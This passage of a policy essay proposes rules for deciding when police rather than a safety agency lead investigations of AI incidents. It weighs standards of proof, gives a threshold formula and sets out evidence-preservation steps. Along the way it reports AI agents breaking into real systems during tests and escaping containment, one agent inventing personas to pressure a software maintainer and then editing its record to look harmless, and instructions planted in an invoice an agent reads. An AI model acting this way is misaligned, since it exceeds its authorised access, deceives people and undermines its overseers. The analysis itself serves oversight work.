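Only the hostile-human trigger should therefore determine who leads. Severe harm should bring emergency help and an immediate call to the police. Evidence of a crime should allow prosecutors to open their own case and serve a preservation notice. If the only suspected crime is a company's recklessness, the safety agency would keep the lead, as the NTSB does when a mechanic was negligent.

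### From a trigger to a list of facts

"Evidence of a hostile human" is still too vague for a duty officer to act on. Public health agencies have faced the same problem. The *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2016), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote with the FBI, warns that a deliberate release of a disease may at first be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. An earlier edition for American agencies gives public health and law enforcement each a list of facts that should prompt a call to the other.

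The health list includes a positive test for a possible biological weapon, a disease in the wrong place or season, and an unusual form of a disease, such as anthrax in the lungs instead of on the skin. The police list includes the seizure of equipment for growing or spreading germs. Nobody has to believe an attack has happened before calling. The CDC says the most important thing is to overcome people's reluctance to share information before they know all the facts.

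After the call, the two sides compare what they have and place the incident in one of three categories.

| Assessment | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | The source is very probably natural | Health officials continue to manage the incident |
| Possible threat | The information suggests that someone may have caused it on purpose | Separate investigations or a joint one |
| Likely threat | There is a reasonable belief that someone caused it on purpose | A joint investigation |

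The category can change as evidence arrives. According to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, the health agency remains part of the investigation even in the highest category, although the FBI leads the criminal side.

The handbook also suggests criteria for starting a joint investigation, including an infection with no known natural source. That criterion would have helped in the Oregon poisonings, but the arson finding in West, Texas, shows the danger of treating an unexplained event as a crime. In an AI incident, the lack of a technical explanation should prompt a call to the FBI but not a transfer of leadership.

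For AI, the safety agency's list could have five kinds of fact that point to a hostile human:

1. Account ownership. Someone ran the agent from a stolen account, or opened one with a false identity or a stolen card.
2. Operator instructions. A person told the agent to attack the real victim, or lied to it to get past its safeguards.
3. Tampering. Someone without authority changed the model or its settings, or planted instructions in material that the agent would read.
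4. Human involvement during the incident. A person approved steps, corrected the agent's mistakes or took over when it got stuck.
5. Benefit. A person collected the stolen data or money, tried to sell it, or demanded payment.

The FBI would need its own list of facts that trigger a transfer, such as a large number of stolen AI account passwords found on a seized computer, or an informant's report that a group was planning to hijack a company's AI agents. The standard of proof determines how many of these facts a transfer requires and how strong the evidence for them must be.

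All five facts require context. In each of the 2026 test incidents, humans had told a model to attack something, but they meant a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. An investigator who saw only the instruction might conclude that someone had ordered an attack on a real business. The test plan would show that the intended target was fictional, so the safety agency needs the right to demand such records from developers and their contractors on the first day.

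Some facts that used to suggest human involvement no longer do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in its tests invented several people and used them to pressure a real software maintainer. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also picked up accounts and materials that another agent had left behind, which from outside would look like a group of people working together. During one of Anthropic's incidents, a model looked for money. False names, concealment, teamwork and an interest in money should all prompt a call, but a transfer needs a link to an actual person.

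The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. In July Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. When its researchers replayed the most worrying case with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an agent writes that a human made it do something, an investigator should look for the human's instruction before believing the agent.

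### The triggers on real cases

Three sets of incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in show how differently the triggers behave.

| Incident | Evidence of a crime | Evidence of a hostile human | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since stolen data is hard to price |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Disputed | No, according to Anthropic's records | No |
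| AISI's test incident, 2026 | Disputed | Yes as it looked to outsiders, no according to AISI's records | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Disputed | Suspected until July 21, then no | No |

The espionage campaign is the easiest case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic disclosed the operation that November. According to Just Security, the group aimed at about thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Shumaker's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker* notes that humans approved the stages.

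The campaign's high degree of automation does not affect whether leadership should transfer. People started the campaign for their own purposes and supervised it, so the account records and instructions alone should have been enough to trigger a transfer. A foreign state's involvement may also affect which security agency takes over. A safety agency would still want to know how the group got around Claude's safeguards, and could investigate that while the security agency led.

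However, the attribution came from Anthropic, and developers have an interest in blaming attackers. An agency taking over should therefore check the underlying records itself, though that interest is no reason to doubt this finding.

The 2026 incidents at Anthropic are harder cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. One model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

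Anthropic's explanation of the incidents shifted from accident toward autonomous misbehaviour. In July, the company thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Under the hostile-human trigger, the change in diagnosis would not affect which agency led, because neither diagnosis involves someone who meant harm. A trigger based on crime would be less stable. Anthropic used "recklessness" for a model's willingness to do harmful things to finish a task, whereas a prosecutor uses the word for a person who ignores a known risk. A hurried official could easily mistake recklessness in Anthropic's sense for evidence of recklessness in the prosecutor's sense.

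Which facts should trigger a transfer may depend on whose records an investigator sees first, as AISI's incident shows. AISI ran a hacking test 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

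If the maintainer had called the police, they would have seen malicious code and what appeared to be several people urging him to accept it. They could reasonably have suspected a hostile human, and AISI's records would have dispelled that suspicion within hours. The episode would not have met a severity trigger, even though AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

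Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents appear to have had materially different causes, and that treating them as the same would lead to the wrong fixes. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, and OpenAI's models broke out of containment. Finding such differences is a safety investigator's job, and once the records were available, all three incidents would have stayed with a safety agency.

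The hardest cases will have more than one cause. A criminal might send an AI agent to steal from one company, and the agent might then break into a hospital that the criminal had never heard of. The lead should still pass to the police, because the criminal's instruction started the incident and he may do it again. But arresting him would not explain why the agent broke into the hospital, or stop another customer's agent from doing the same.

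## How much proof a transfer should require

Suppose investigators at the bank find an odd line of text in an invoice that the AI agent read just before it started copying files. The line could be a planted instruction or a supplier's clumsy note about where to send receipts. The proof needed before the police take the lead depends on how much harm would come from missing an attack and how much from mistaking an accident for one. Missing an attack usually does less harm once someone has secured the evidence, so if the rules require investigators to preserve evidence early, they can also require more proof before the lead changes hands.

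### The legal ladder

American law already has standards of proof that range from weak to strong. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of judges in the journal *Judicature*, describes most of them.

1. Suspicion. In everyday use this can be a hunch. To stop and frisk someone, a police officer needs "reasonable articulable suspicion", which has to rest on facts the officer can state.
2. Reasonable indication. Specific facts suggest that something may be so. This phrase comes from the rules for FBI investigations, and courts use it much less than the others.
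3. Probable cause. There are reasonable grounds for belief, enough for an arrest or a search. The name misleads people, because the belief does not have to be more likely true than false.
4. Preponderance of the evidence. The claim is more likely true than not. Most civil lawsuits turn on this standard.
5. Clear and convincing evidence. Courts ask for this when a mistake would be especially serious, for example before they end a parent's rights over a child.

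Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, is stricter than all of these. A transfer does not convict anyone, so it does not require that much certainty.

### Where the transport rule stands

The FBI has no general charter from Congress. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains that the FBI works under guidelines that the Attorney General issues. Those guidelines use almost the same words as the statute that makes the NTSB give up leadership of an investigation.

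Before 2002, the Justice Department's *Attorney General's Guidelines on General Crimes, Racketeering Enterprise and Domestic Security/Terrorism Investigations* let the FBI open a full investigation when facts "reasonably indicate[d]" a federal crime. This standard was "substantially lower than probable cause". An agent could weigh anything a prudent investigator would consider, but needed specific facts rather than "a mere hunch". The 2002 revision, which Justia's *Investigations* reproduces, kept that definition.

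The Justice Department replaced those guidelines in 2008 with three graded steps. An agent needs no factual basis to begin an "assessment", which mostly means checking records and asking questions. A preliminary investigation requires some information or an allegation, and it must end within six months unless a supervisor extends it. A full investigation requires "an articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates that a crime "has or may have occurred".

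The transport statute doesn't define "reasonably indicate". The Attorney General applies both the statute and the guidelines, so the guidelines are the best available evidence of what the phrase means when an aircraft crashes. Paragraph (B), the transfer rule, therefore belongs on the second rung, probably at its lower edge, because Congress wrote "may have been caused". Paragraph (C) is on the first rung because a federal agency's suspicion is enough to protect evidence. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation summarised the transfer rule as applying "when it appears" that an intentional criminal act caused the accident. That sounds stricter than the statute, but a court would start from the statute's words.

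The FBI needs about as much evidence to take over a crash inquiry as it needs to open a full case of its own, which isn't much. Michael Horowitz (2019), then the Justice Department's inspector general, told senators that the FBI's limited information was enough to open its 2016 inquiry into the Trump campaign and Russia because the rules set a "low threshold".

A low threshold makes sense for opening a case. Agents can interview a suspect's neighbours while the NTSB's engineers examine a bolt, and a mistaken suspicion wastes some of the agents' time. If the agents take priority access to the bolt, they also hinder the engineers and may endanger everyone flying in the same type of aircraft. The standards for opening a case and for taking priority over evidence are nearly the same, even though a mistake in the second can do much more damage.

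### What judges think the words mean

Nobody seems to have asked attorneys general how likely a crime must be before circumstances "reasonably indicate" one, but researchers have asked judges about related standards. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reported an early mail survey of trial judges. For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff wrote to every federal judge, and 195 returned a questionnaire about nine legal phrases. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

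| Standard | McCauliff: average | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*: average | Standard deviation in the later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

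The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary around the average. Judges agree fairly well about the standards that decide trials. They disagree most about reasonable suspicion and probable cause, the standards most similar to the one in the transport rule.

The judges in McCauliff's survey disagreed widely about probable cause. Of 166 judges, 34 put it at 30 percent or lower, and 36 put it at 60 percent or higher. They also rated "reasonable cause" about four percentage points lower than "probable cause", although the Supreme Court treats the two as equivalent. One judge left "reasonable suspicion" blank because he said he had never heard of it.

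These surveys have limits. Most of the federal judges McCauliff wrote to did not fill in her questionnaire, and the later researchers say they used a convenience sample. Several judges told McCauliff that a percentage means little without a case to decide. Still, the averages changed little over three decades, apart from a rise of about 12 points for reasonable suspicion. If reasonable indication is "substantially lower than probable cause", most of these judges would probably put it below 40 percent. The spread in the judges' answers suggests that one Attorney General might read the phrase as 10 percent and the next as 50.

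### Setting the bar by the cost of each mistake

Louis Kaplow's article *Burden of Proof* points out that a standard of proof divides errors between wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act. A doctor who waits for near-certain test results will rarely treat a healthy patient but will leave more sick ones untreated. The same trade-off gives a simple formula for a transfer.

Let p be the probability that the incident was an attack. Let F be the harm from a wrong transfer, in which the police take the lead although there was no attacker. Engineers stop talking, tests are delayed, and other users of the same model hear about a fault later than they should. Let M be the harm from a missed transfer, in which the safety agency keeps the lead although there was an attacker, who may escape, destroy evidence or strike again. Correct decisions count as causing no harm.

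- If the lead moves, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If the lead stays, the decision is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.
- Moving the lead is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
- Rearranged, that means p must exceed F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed attack is relative to a wrong transfer. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the preponderance standard. If a missed attack is four times as bad (F = 1 and M = 4), the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent.

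We can check the formula against criminal law. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives 10/11, or about 91 percent. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues note in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that theorists have linked Blackstone's ratio to a standard of about 90 percent, which is also the average judges gave.

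Lewis Schiliro of the FBI argued that even a 10 percent chance of a missile crew under the flight path justified a hard investigation of TWA 800. Under the formula, a 10 percent threshold is right if missing a real crew would be nine times as bad as looking for one that didn't exist. That is easy to believe about opening an investigation, but harder to believe about controlling the hangar, because a wrong decision there also delayed the search for a fault in other 747s.

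In the EgyptAir case the only suspect was dead, so failing to transfer the investigation of a deliberate crash would have done less harm. If it would have done only a quarter as much harm as a wrong transfer, the FBI should not have taken over unless the evidence made a deliberate crash more than 80 percent likely.

Clear and convincing evidence, or a probability of about 75 percent, would be the right standard if a wrong transfer were three times as bad as a missed attack. That might be true of a transfer that permanently ended the safety inquiry. The standard would be far too strict for a transfer that moved only investigative priority for a few weeks, because a wrong transfer of that kind would do much less harm.

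### What early preservation changes

Much of the harm from a missed attack comes from lost evidence, such as deleted logs and wiped servers. A preservation notice can prevent most of that loss without transferring the lead. If a notice cuts M from 4 to 1.5 and F stays at 1, the threshold for a transfer rises from 20 percent to 1/2.5, or 40 percent.

The safety agency can then keep the lead for longer, because the police will find the logs intact if the incident turns out to be a crime. The remaining 1.5 is for harms that a notice can't prevent, such as a suspect leaving the country.

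The notice has its own threshold. If a needless notice causes a loss of 0.1, mostly from copying disks and storing logs, and a notice prevents a loss of 2.5 when there was an attack, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1/2.6, or about 4 percent. On these numbers, an agency should send the notice once the probability of an attack reaches 4 percent, but wait until it is ten times as high before asking for the lead.

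Notices should be less disruptive in AI incidents than in crashes, because both agencies can work from identical copies of a log, while they would have to share a physical part such as an aircraft's tail bolt. A notice could still delay containment if a company has to copy a server before wiping it while an uncontrolled AI agent is running on its network. Containment should take priority over copying when the two conflict.

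A notice helps less if the suspect works for the AI developer, because notifying the developer may warn him. It also helps less if the attacker is still inside a hospital's network, because M stays high however many logs the hospital saves. In that second case, the lower threshold of 20 percent, or something below it, is still right.

### The July 2026 evidence as a worked example

The Hugging Face break-in shows how an estimate might change as evidence comes in. The probabilities below are invented, and nobody is known to have made such a calculation at the time.

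When Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, it assumed that a person had aimed the agent at the company. We can start with an estimate of 70 percent for an attack, or odds of 70 to 30.

The first clue is that the agent only simulated its destructive cloud commands, which is odd for a saboteur. Suppose this clue is half as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. That halves the odds of an attack to 35 to 30, a probability of about 54 percent.

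Then the intruder's actions match the logs of OpenAI's own hacking test. Suppose such a match is a hundred times more likely if there was no attack. The match then cuts the odds of an attack from 35:30 to 0.35:30, a probability of about 1 percent.

The first two estimates exceed both the 20 and 40 percent thresholds. Following the formula mechanically would have given the FBI the lead from July 16 until the logs matched, even though there was no attacker. The 70 percent estimate was reasonable given what people knew, so that result would have been bad luck rather than a flaw in the arithmetic. But there are two reasons to hesitate before transferring the lead on such an estimate.

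The 70 percent estimate came mostly from a general belief about who breaks into computers, and no fact in the case identified a person. The Supreme Court has held that for probable cause, the belief in guilt must be "particularized" to the person the police want to search or seize. The reasonable indication standard also requires specific facts, although they may point to a crime without identifying anyone. A handoff rule for AI should require at least one fact that links a human to the incident, however high the estimate is. Otherwise, if people widely believed that attackers cause most AI incidents, the police would take over nearly every incident on the first day.

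The formula also compares moving the lead now with never moving it, but an official can often wait a day. Suppose the probability of an attacker is 54 percent, and someone can ask the leading labs to check their logs and get answers that will settle the matter by tomorrow. If a day's delay causes a loss of 0.2 when there really is an attacker, the expected loss from waiting is 0.54 × 0.2, or about 0.11, compared with 0.46 × 1, or 0.46, from transferring now. Even if a quick return of the lead halved the loss from transferring, it would still be more than twice the loss from waiting. Waiting is much less attractive if the decisive evidence is months away.

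### Where the arithmetic can mislead

People will disagree about F and M in predictable ways, because a safety agency notices the interviews it loses and the FBI thinks about the suspects who get away. The Supreme Court justices had a similar dispute in *Santosky v. Kramer*, the 1982 case that raised the standard of proof for ending parental rights. As McCauliff describes it, the majority and the dissent agreed that the standard should reflect the risk of error but disagreed about how to weigh the parents' interests against the child's.

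Officials can disagree about how much worse a missed attack is than a wrong transfer and still make the same decision in many cases. If one official thinks a missed attack is nine times as bad and another thinks it is one and a half times as bad, their thresholds for a transfer are 10 and 40 percent. Both would transfer leadership at 70 percent and neither would at 1 percent, so they would disagree only about cases between the two thresholds. Congress or the agencies could also set the ratio before anyone knows which side a particular case will favour.

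The starting estimate of how often AI incidents are attacks is a bigger problem, because there is so little to base it on. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor, dated July 20. The AI-written summary attributes the breach to an autonomous agent without identifying who, if anyone, had sent it. The next day, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An estimate based on entries like this one would rely on guesses about causes. It would also omit incidents that nobody noticed, like the break-ins that Anthropic found only when it searched its old test records.

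Different starting points change the worked example as follows.

| Starting estimate of an attack | After the first clue | After the log match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 54% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 4% |

The choice of base rate hardly matters after the log match, but after the weaker clue it determines whether the estimate passes the 40 percent threshold. One estimate is 33 percent, and the other two are above 40. The practical response is to spend the first days looking for evidence as strong as the log match, because arguing about base rates will not settle the question.

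*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Martin and Schum, 1987) sets out to measure a standard of proof by how far the evidence has to move someone's prior opinion. The study had only 15 students, but the idea is useful here. An official who initially puts the probability of an attack at 10 percent needs evidence six times as likely with an attack as without one to reach a 40 percent threshold. One who starts at 70 percent needs no evidence, which is another reason to insist on specific facts.

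Clues also overlap. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but an intruder who only simulates destructive commands is also less likely to alter the models, so this second clue partly repeats the first. An investigator who treated it as separate, and again half as likely under an attack, would cut the estimate from 54 to 37 percent, just enough to keep the lead with the safety agency. Once she knows about the simulated commands, though, the untouched models are probably not very surprising, so the estimate should stay close to 54 percent.

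The log match shows where the agent came from, but not whether someone at OpenAI had told it to attack Hugging Face, so it proves less than the example assumes. The match would be just as likely if a malicious insider had sent the agent as if nobody had, so it doesn't help rule out an insider. If 2 of the original 70 points were assigned to that possibility, the final estimate would be about 4 percent instead of 1. That is far too low for a transfer, but about high enough to keep a preservation notice in force until someone independent has read the instructions for the test. Those instructions are the best way to check OpenAI's description of its models' actions as "unintended" in its technical report.

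### From percentages back to words

The most common complaint is that officials don't think in percentages. The Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Judges told McCauliff that they found percentages mechanical and did not think in them. Richard Feynman, the physicist who helped investigate the *Challenger* disaster, criticised NASA for turning engineers' personal judgements into numbers that made the shuttle look absurdly safe.

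People can also give a number more authority than anyone intended. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* opens with a robbery victim in Washington who rated her confidence in an identification at "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court threw out the finding against the accused boy, partly because the judges surveyed by Simon and Mahan had put proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". He had a point, since the witness was probably not reporting a measured probability.

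Verbal standards have worked less well than the critics suggest, though. In a 1985 study of mock jurors, which the same article reviews, changing the legal definition of the burden of proof made no difference to verdicts, but jurors told to require 51, 71 or 91 percent certainty acquitted more often as the figure rose. The UN's climate panel used "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, and members of the public took it to mean 65 to 75 percent. Readers understood best when they saw the phrase and the number together.

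The numbers are therefore most useful to the people who write the rule. They can argue about the costs, calculate rough thresholds, and then describe each step in words, with a percentage beside each description as a guide. An official in the middle of an incident would decide which description fits the evidence, and would never have to produce a figure like 54 percent. Using the invented costs above, the steps for AI incidents might look like this.

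| What happens | What the official must find | Rough guide |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice | A reason to suspect an attack | 5% |
| Police receive copies of the evidence and may attend tests | Specific facts reasonably indicate an attack | 20% |
| Transfer of the lead | Specific facts link a person to the incident and make an attack nearly as likely as not | 40% |
| Emergency transfer | Specific facts link a person to the incident, and another attack may be close | 20% |

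Under these steps, Hugging Face's report would have led to a notice on July 16 and probably to evidence being shared with the FBI. If a safety agency had existed, it would have kept the lead, because nothing connected the agent to a person who meant harm.

The third step requires more proof than the transport rule does. That seems right for AI, because digital evidence is easier to copy than wreckage and an incident may well have no human culprit. A government that cannot enforce preservation notices should keep the transport rule's lower standard, since its M would still be close to 4. Returning the lead needs its own threshold, because the first transfer has already caused disruption by then.

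Graded steps can still fail if the person applying them wants a particular answer. Brzozowski (2025), who was the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism for ten years, gives an example in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules*. He argues that a December 2025 memo from Attorney General Pam Bondi left the FBI's guidelines in place and "simply works around them" by directing money, analysts and a tip line toward one political movement. If agents search hard enough in one direction, they will usually find some specific fact to cite.

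Percentages wouldn't prevent that, because a determined official can also pick a convenient starting estimate. A written record would make it easier to catch. The FBI's older guidelines required a supervisor to make sure the facts justifying a full investigation were written down. A rule for AI could require the same before each step, along with a record of the facts that point the other way. An official at the bank who cites the odd line in the invoice would then also have to write down that the server named in that line belongs to the supplier.

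## Who decides, and how the handover is carried out

Suppose the bank's supplier says it never wrote the odd line in the invoice. Someone had used a stolen password to get into its email account, add the line and send the invoice. This links a person to the incident and would probably justify giving the police the lead. Someone still has to make that decision, perhaps while the AI agent is copying files. The safety agency then has to hand over the lead without losing evidence or failing to warn other banks.

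The best arrangement is probably for the safety agency and the Justice Department to decide together within about a day, with a neutral official to settle disagreements.

### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General, after consulting the safety agency | Hours | Strong on crime, weak on AI | Good | High, since the president can dismiss the Attorney General |
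| Both agencies jointly | Hours if they agree, no natural limit if they don't | Strong on both | Good if safety staff have clearances | Moderate, since two leaders would have to give in |
| Neutral official or panel | About a day | Depends on the staff | Good for one official, harder for a panel | Lower |
| Court | Hours if urgent, weeks if contested | Strong on evidence, weak on AI | Good, using sealed filings | Lowest |

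Giving the decision to the Attorney General, as the transport rule does, makes one person answerable for it and may make decisions more consistent. At a July 2000 hearing recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000), the NTSB's managing director, Daniel Campbell, said that independent local US attorneys often made the decisions about prosecution, and he welcomed any steps toward consistency. But with a single decider, anyone seeking to influence the decision needs to pressure only one person. If the reports about EgyptAir 990 are right, a foreign president's request stopped a transfer. In an AI case, the pressure might come from a developer whose models the government uses.

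A joint decision brings together engineers who understand the agent's logs and detectives who understand stolen accounts. Each side has to persuade people who may prefer the opposite answer. This works badly when one agency is much larger, as the FBI was in the 1996 investigation of TWA Flight 800, because the larger agency can take control without the other's agreement. A joint decision should therefore take effect only when both agencies have signed it.

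A neutral official might be a retired judge with a security clearance and a small technical staff. The judge would have no inquiry of their own to protect, but would see few cases and so need regular exercises to stay ready. The chief inspector who settles evidence disputes on Britain's railways can decide quickly, but also runs one of the two inquiries.

Courts can act quickly, and judges can approve an urgent search warrant within hours. But a judge in an urgent case often hears only one side, and an American federal court might refuse to settle a dispute between two agencies of the same government. A court is a more natural choice to decide the handover in countries such as France, where an investigating judge may already be directing the criminal inquiry. In the United States, judges would be more useful for authorising searches and hearing companies' complaints afterwards.

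Whoever decides should have no stake in the incident. Guy Lewis ran the ValuJet prosecution in Miami as acting US attorney because the US attorney had once represented SabreTech, the company under investigation. An AI rule should disqualify anyone who has worked for the developer or owns its shares. It should also cover government bodies that run agents themselves. In the July 2026 test incident, the agents belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, so the conduct of the body with the most safety expertise needed examining.

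### Deadlines for a system that is still running

European air crash investigators may have to wait up to two weeks for judicial consent before a destructive test. That is too long for a running AI system. OpenAI's agents were still taking over company servers eleven days after their escape, so the episode could have ended before a two-week deadline passed.

If the system is still running, the two agencies should have 24 hours to decide after either one asks for a transfer. If they disagree, the neutral official should have another 12 hours to decide. If nobody decides in time, the safety agency should keep the lead, since a preservation notice will already be protecting the evidence. Nobody should wait for any of these deadlines before stopping the system.

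Emergencies need a faster process, so the Attorney General should be able to transfer the lead alone for 72 hours if the evidence meets the standard for an emergency transfer. The transfer would then lapse unless both agencies or the neutral official confirmed it.

Once the system has stopped and investigators have secure copies of the evidence, the agencies could take a week to decide. A decision on the first day would then bring less benefit and be more likely to be wrong.

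### What the decision should record

The U.S. Code does not require the Attorney General to explain a finding. For an AI incident, the written determination should record:

1. who made the decision, whom they consulted, and when;
2. which incident and which systems it covers;
3. the facts that link a person to the incident, the facts that point the other way, and who supplied each one;
4. the standard of proof, and why the evidence meets it;
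5. which rights move to the police and which stay with the safety agency;
6. who handles containment and safety warnings, and when the agencies will review the decision.

At the bank, the determination would cover the agent and the supplier's hijacked email account, but not every agent built on the same model, because the safety agency may need to examine those urgently.

Agencies need the list of rights because they disagree about what "priority" includes. According to the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the Board had proposed that other federal agencies contact its lead investigator before questioning witnesses or gathering records. The Department of Transportation replied that priority did not give the Board exclusive control over how other agencies gathered information. It also warned that waiting for approval could delay urgent safety orders. The Board redrafted the section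 to follow the statute more closely.

The agencies should publicly announce a transfer and its date straight away. If the announcement would warn a suspect, they could delay it for a fixed period.

### Early notice and advance arrangements

The safety agency should contact the police long before it is ready to give up the lead. According to ICAO training slides, a crash investigator need not be "absolutely sure" of unlawful interference before alerting the security authorities under Annex 13, and the interference need not have caused the accident.

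Article 12 of the European Union's Regulation 996/2010, which governs air accident investigations, requires the investigator to inform the competent authorities and immediately share relevant information with them. The investigator may also hand over material if they ask for it. The safety agency keeps the right to continue its own investigation, even if another authority takes control of the site.

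The two texts also differ on planning. ICAO recommends that safety and judicial authorities cooperate, and suggests six subjects for them to agree on:

- access to the site;
- preservation of evidence and access to it;
- briefings on the progress of each inquiry;
- exchange of information;
- appropriate use of safety information;
- resolution of conflicts.

In the EU, member states must make advance arrangements that cover all six and send them to the European Commission, which passes them to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. This makes it harder for agencies to put off the work until after a crash. But neither text says who should win most disputes, so each country still has to decide.

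In an AI incident, the "site" may be servers and accounts belonging to several companies in different countries. The arrangements should specify who contacts each company and which official can answer at night. The agencies should also rehearse these arrangements, because a two-year-old telephone list won't help much while an AI agent is running.

### Freezing the evidence

In the bank's case, the preservation notice would go to the bank, the AI developer, the cloud company that runs the model, the supplier's email provider, and the company hosting the outside server.

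Some records may disappear before anyone sends a notice. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic could trace its model's January break-in because its own test records had survived. Ordinary customer logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then.

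An AI rule should copy Article 13 of the European Union's air accident regulation, which requires everyone involved in an accident to preserve relevant records without waiting to be asked. American law already lets the government order communications and remote computing providers to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. Some AI developers may not count as such providers, so the AI rule should name developers explicitly.

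The next step is an inventory of what exists and who has it. It should cover at least the following.

| What to freeze | What it includes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, documents the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Whether a planted instruction came before the copying |
| Model version | The exact model and a record of recent changes | Whether someone altered it, and who else uses it |
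| System settings | Standing instructions, permissions, safety filters, randomness settings and the software connecting the model to its tools | Whether a mistake gave the agent too much access |
| Account records | Identity and payment details, login addresses, access keys and human approvals | Who was operating the agent |
| Connected tools | Records from email systems, databases and browsers, before and after the incident | What the agent did, independently of the developer's logs |

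Investigators need both the model version and the settings to rerun the incident. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's output. They add that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

Whoever copies a file should record its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Both agencies should sign the inventory and keep a copy, so that neither has to take dictation as the NTSB did in the TWA 800 case.

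### When the developer may be a suspect

The developer usually has the activity logs, the model and the account records. But it may have been careless, or one of its employees may have sabotaged the model. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. But investigators can't simply exclude the developer, because they need its engineers to explain the system.

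The NTSB faces a similar problem in its party system. Company representatives sign a form, the *Certification of Party Representative*, before taking part in an investigation. The form prohibits companies from withholding any relevant information and prohibits their representatives from sharing what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation without permission. The Board can remove a company that breaks the rules.

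Removal would be a weaker threat to an AI developer, because the safety agency may have no other way to run the model. The rule should also penalize withholding or destroying evidence, and require a named executive to certify that the company has handed over everything on the inventory.

The developer's engineers should explain where the records are, but independent specialists should copy them while both agencies watch. Investigators should then compare the copies with records the developer does not control. If the bank's network records show the agent sending files at 3:10 a.m. and the developer's log has a gap from 3:00 to 3:30, someone has to explain the gap.

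The model itself may be too valuable to take away, since a thief who copied it could run it without the developer's controls. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. In either case, the investigators should check the model's hash before each test to confirm that the developer hasn't substituted a repaired version.

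If detectives suspect a particular employee, an ordinary preservation notice could alert that person. They may instead need to serve a sealed warrant on the cloud company or ask one trusted executive to preserve the records quietly.

### Custody and access

An independent custodian should usually hold the sealed original of digital evidence, since both agencies can work from identical copies. The police can then have priority in interviews and searches without taking the only copy of the logs.

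Some evidence still exists in only one place, such as the data in a running server's memory, which disappears when someone switches the server off. The agencies should agree in advance who captures that data, and the police should have first claim on such evidence after a transfer. As with aircraft parts, the other agency should be able to watch and object, but the time limit should be hours instead of weeks.

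ICAO recommends that accident investigators keep only copies of records where possible, and requires states to direct requests for a record to its original source where available. Under the same rule, a detective investigating an incident at a bank would get the payment log from the bank rather than from the safety agency. This keeps prosecutors from using the safety agency as a convenient source of evidence.

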